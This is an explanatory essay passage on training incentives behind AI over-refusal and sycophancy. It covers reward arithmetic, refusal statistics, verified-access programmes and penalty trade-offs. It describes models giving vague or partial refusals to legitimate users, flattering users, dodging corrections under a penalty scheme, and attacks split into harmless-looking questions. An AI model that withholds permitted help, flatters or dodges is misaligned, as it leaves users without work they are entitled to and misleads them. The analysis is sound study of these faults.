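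Those graders could bring back the incentive to withhold a good answer. Suppose the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A vague overview has a helpfulness of 0.5 and always gets a safety score of 1, so its reward is 0.5. A detailed, harmless answer has a helpfulness of 0.9 but looks risky, so the safety grader gives it 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is $0.9p$, which is lower than the vague overview's when $p$ is below about 56%. In that case, the model would no longer refuse the defender, but its answer would be polite and too general to use.

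There is little evidence on such partial answers, partly because many tests don't count them. Yuan and colleagues counted them by having people read every reply.

| Model | Harmless prompts fully refused | Harmless prompts partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 12.8% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 23.4% | 4.0% |

For the two models that refused least, most of the remaining failures were partial, so a count of full refusals would have missed them. But the partial category is mixed. Some answers in it begin with a refusal and then help, and others misunderstand the question. It also includes a model's reply that it doesn't know Harry Potter's passport number, which is hardly a failure. About half of DeepSeek-R1's partial refusals were on questions about fictional characters' private details. These results don't measure how often GPT-5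 or its successors give empty answers.

Scoring one answer at a time also misses attacks split into innocent-looking questions, like those that testers tried on Fable 5.1.

### Checking who is asking

Some legitimate work needs an answer that would be dangerous in an attacker's hands, and no way of scoring the text can solve this problem. In biology, Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. People with bad intentions can describe their work in the same terms, so developers have begun to check who the user is.

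Anthropic's generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work", according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), though the models still help with secure coding. Since October 2026, security workers have been able to apply for three levels of looser safeguards, under terms set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision | Maximum users |
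|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | None | 25 |

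Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs an accreditation or a similar public record. A small firm without one can qualify if it has been registered for a year, has at least two certified testers and can document recent work. Every level forbids some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, and members generally have to let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse.

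Hugging Face's staff, whom commercial guardrails blocked during a break-in, would now have a category that fits their work. They would have to apply in advance, since even two days is a long wait during an attack. The students in the defence competition fit less well. Anthropic's examples of eligible individuals are independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, who find flaws for a reward. People on the free plan can't join, and an independent tester who writes exploits for a living can get only Defense Access. Security companies can't yet offer customers a product that lets them prompt the less restricted model directly.

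Access in biology is even narrower. In late August 2026, Anthropic was enrolling the first participants in a programme for life scientists, and everyone else in biology and chemistry had to use its Opus models for professional research. A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, as available only to a set of US organisations, though the company planned to add international partners. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes that model's successor as open only to vetted applicants. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

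These rules let AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out, in a field where talent, data and infrastructure used to matter most. A careful defender that fails the check is still subject to the safeguards that cause the false positives.

In the theory, a good mechanic can escape suspicion by making a payment that a bad one won't copy. Verification is similar, except that the customer provides the proof. It works only to the extent that the proof is hard to fake, which may be why Anthropic requires members to use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys every seven days. A verified employee can also still have bad intentions.

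Verifying a user's credentials changes how the safeguards treat that user, but a model that has learned to avoid a subject may still avoid it. Anthropic warns approved members that they may still encounter both classifier blocks and refusals by the model itself. Verification also doesn't reduce sycophancy, and could make it worse. Base models already defer more to a professor than to a stranger described as unreliable, so a model might challenge a wrong diagnosis less when it comes from a verified doctor than when it comes from the patient.

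### Teaching reasons

All of these methods try to correct the incentives. Another possibility is to train a model that responds less to incentives, like the mechanics in the theory who keep their customers because they are honest on principle.

Kutasov and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026) tried something like this on older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on that test but not on separate audits.

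That last result is a concern for every design based on examples, including matched pairs, because a model trained on XSTest-style pairs may get better at pairs of that kind and little else. But training on examples may generalise better when the goal is to reduce over-refusal. In the work on refusal triggers, a small set of targeted examples nearly ended refusals of maths problems that looked nothing like the examples. This may be because undoing a crude habit takes less understanding than acting well in an unfamiliar dilemma.

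A model can also learn to recite reasons without acting on them. It might explain very well why honesty matters and then tell a patient what the patient wants to hear. Later training that optimises strongly for a biased reward can also bring flattery back, even in a model that had learned to flatter very rarely.

### Has any design been tried on both faults?

The closest is the plain price, which researchers have tried on sycophancy and on over-refusal in separate experiments.

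| Design | Sycophancy | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Used to measure models | Pairs exist, but researchers scored the halves separately |
| Price or penalty | Reduced it under best-of-$N$ selection | Reduced it at OpenAI, in a crude form |
| Safe completions | Not the aim | More helpful answers from GPT-5, by OpenAI's account |
| Trusted access | Doesn't apply | In use, without published refusal rates |
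| Teaching reasons | Main test was on ethical dilemmas | Main test was on ethical dilemmas |

Separate experiments on sycophancy and over-refusal can miss cases where fixing one makes the other worse. Suppose a model responds to false beliefs by agreeing 20% of the time, correcting 70% and dodging 10%. Raters score agreement at 1, a dodge at 0.3 and a correction at 0. With $\beta = 5$, the formula of Shapira and colleagues gives a penalty of about 0.93, which keeps agreement at 20% as intended. But because dodges don't count as agreement, they aren't penalized and rise to 31% of answers, while corrections fall to 49%. A test of sycophancy would show no change, even though the model now withholds the correction far more often.

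Adding a 0.3 penalty for a dodge as well, and raising the agreement penalty to 1, would return all three to where they started. To set the two penalties, a developer has to measure both faults in the same model. In a call for proposals on users' wellbeing, Anthropic asks for tests that count a model's failures both when it goes along with too much and when it refuses too much.
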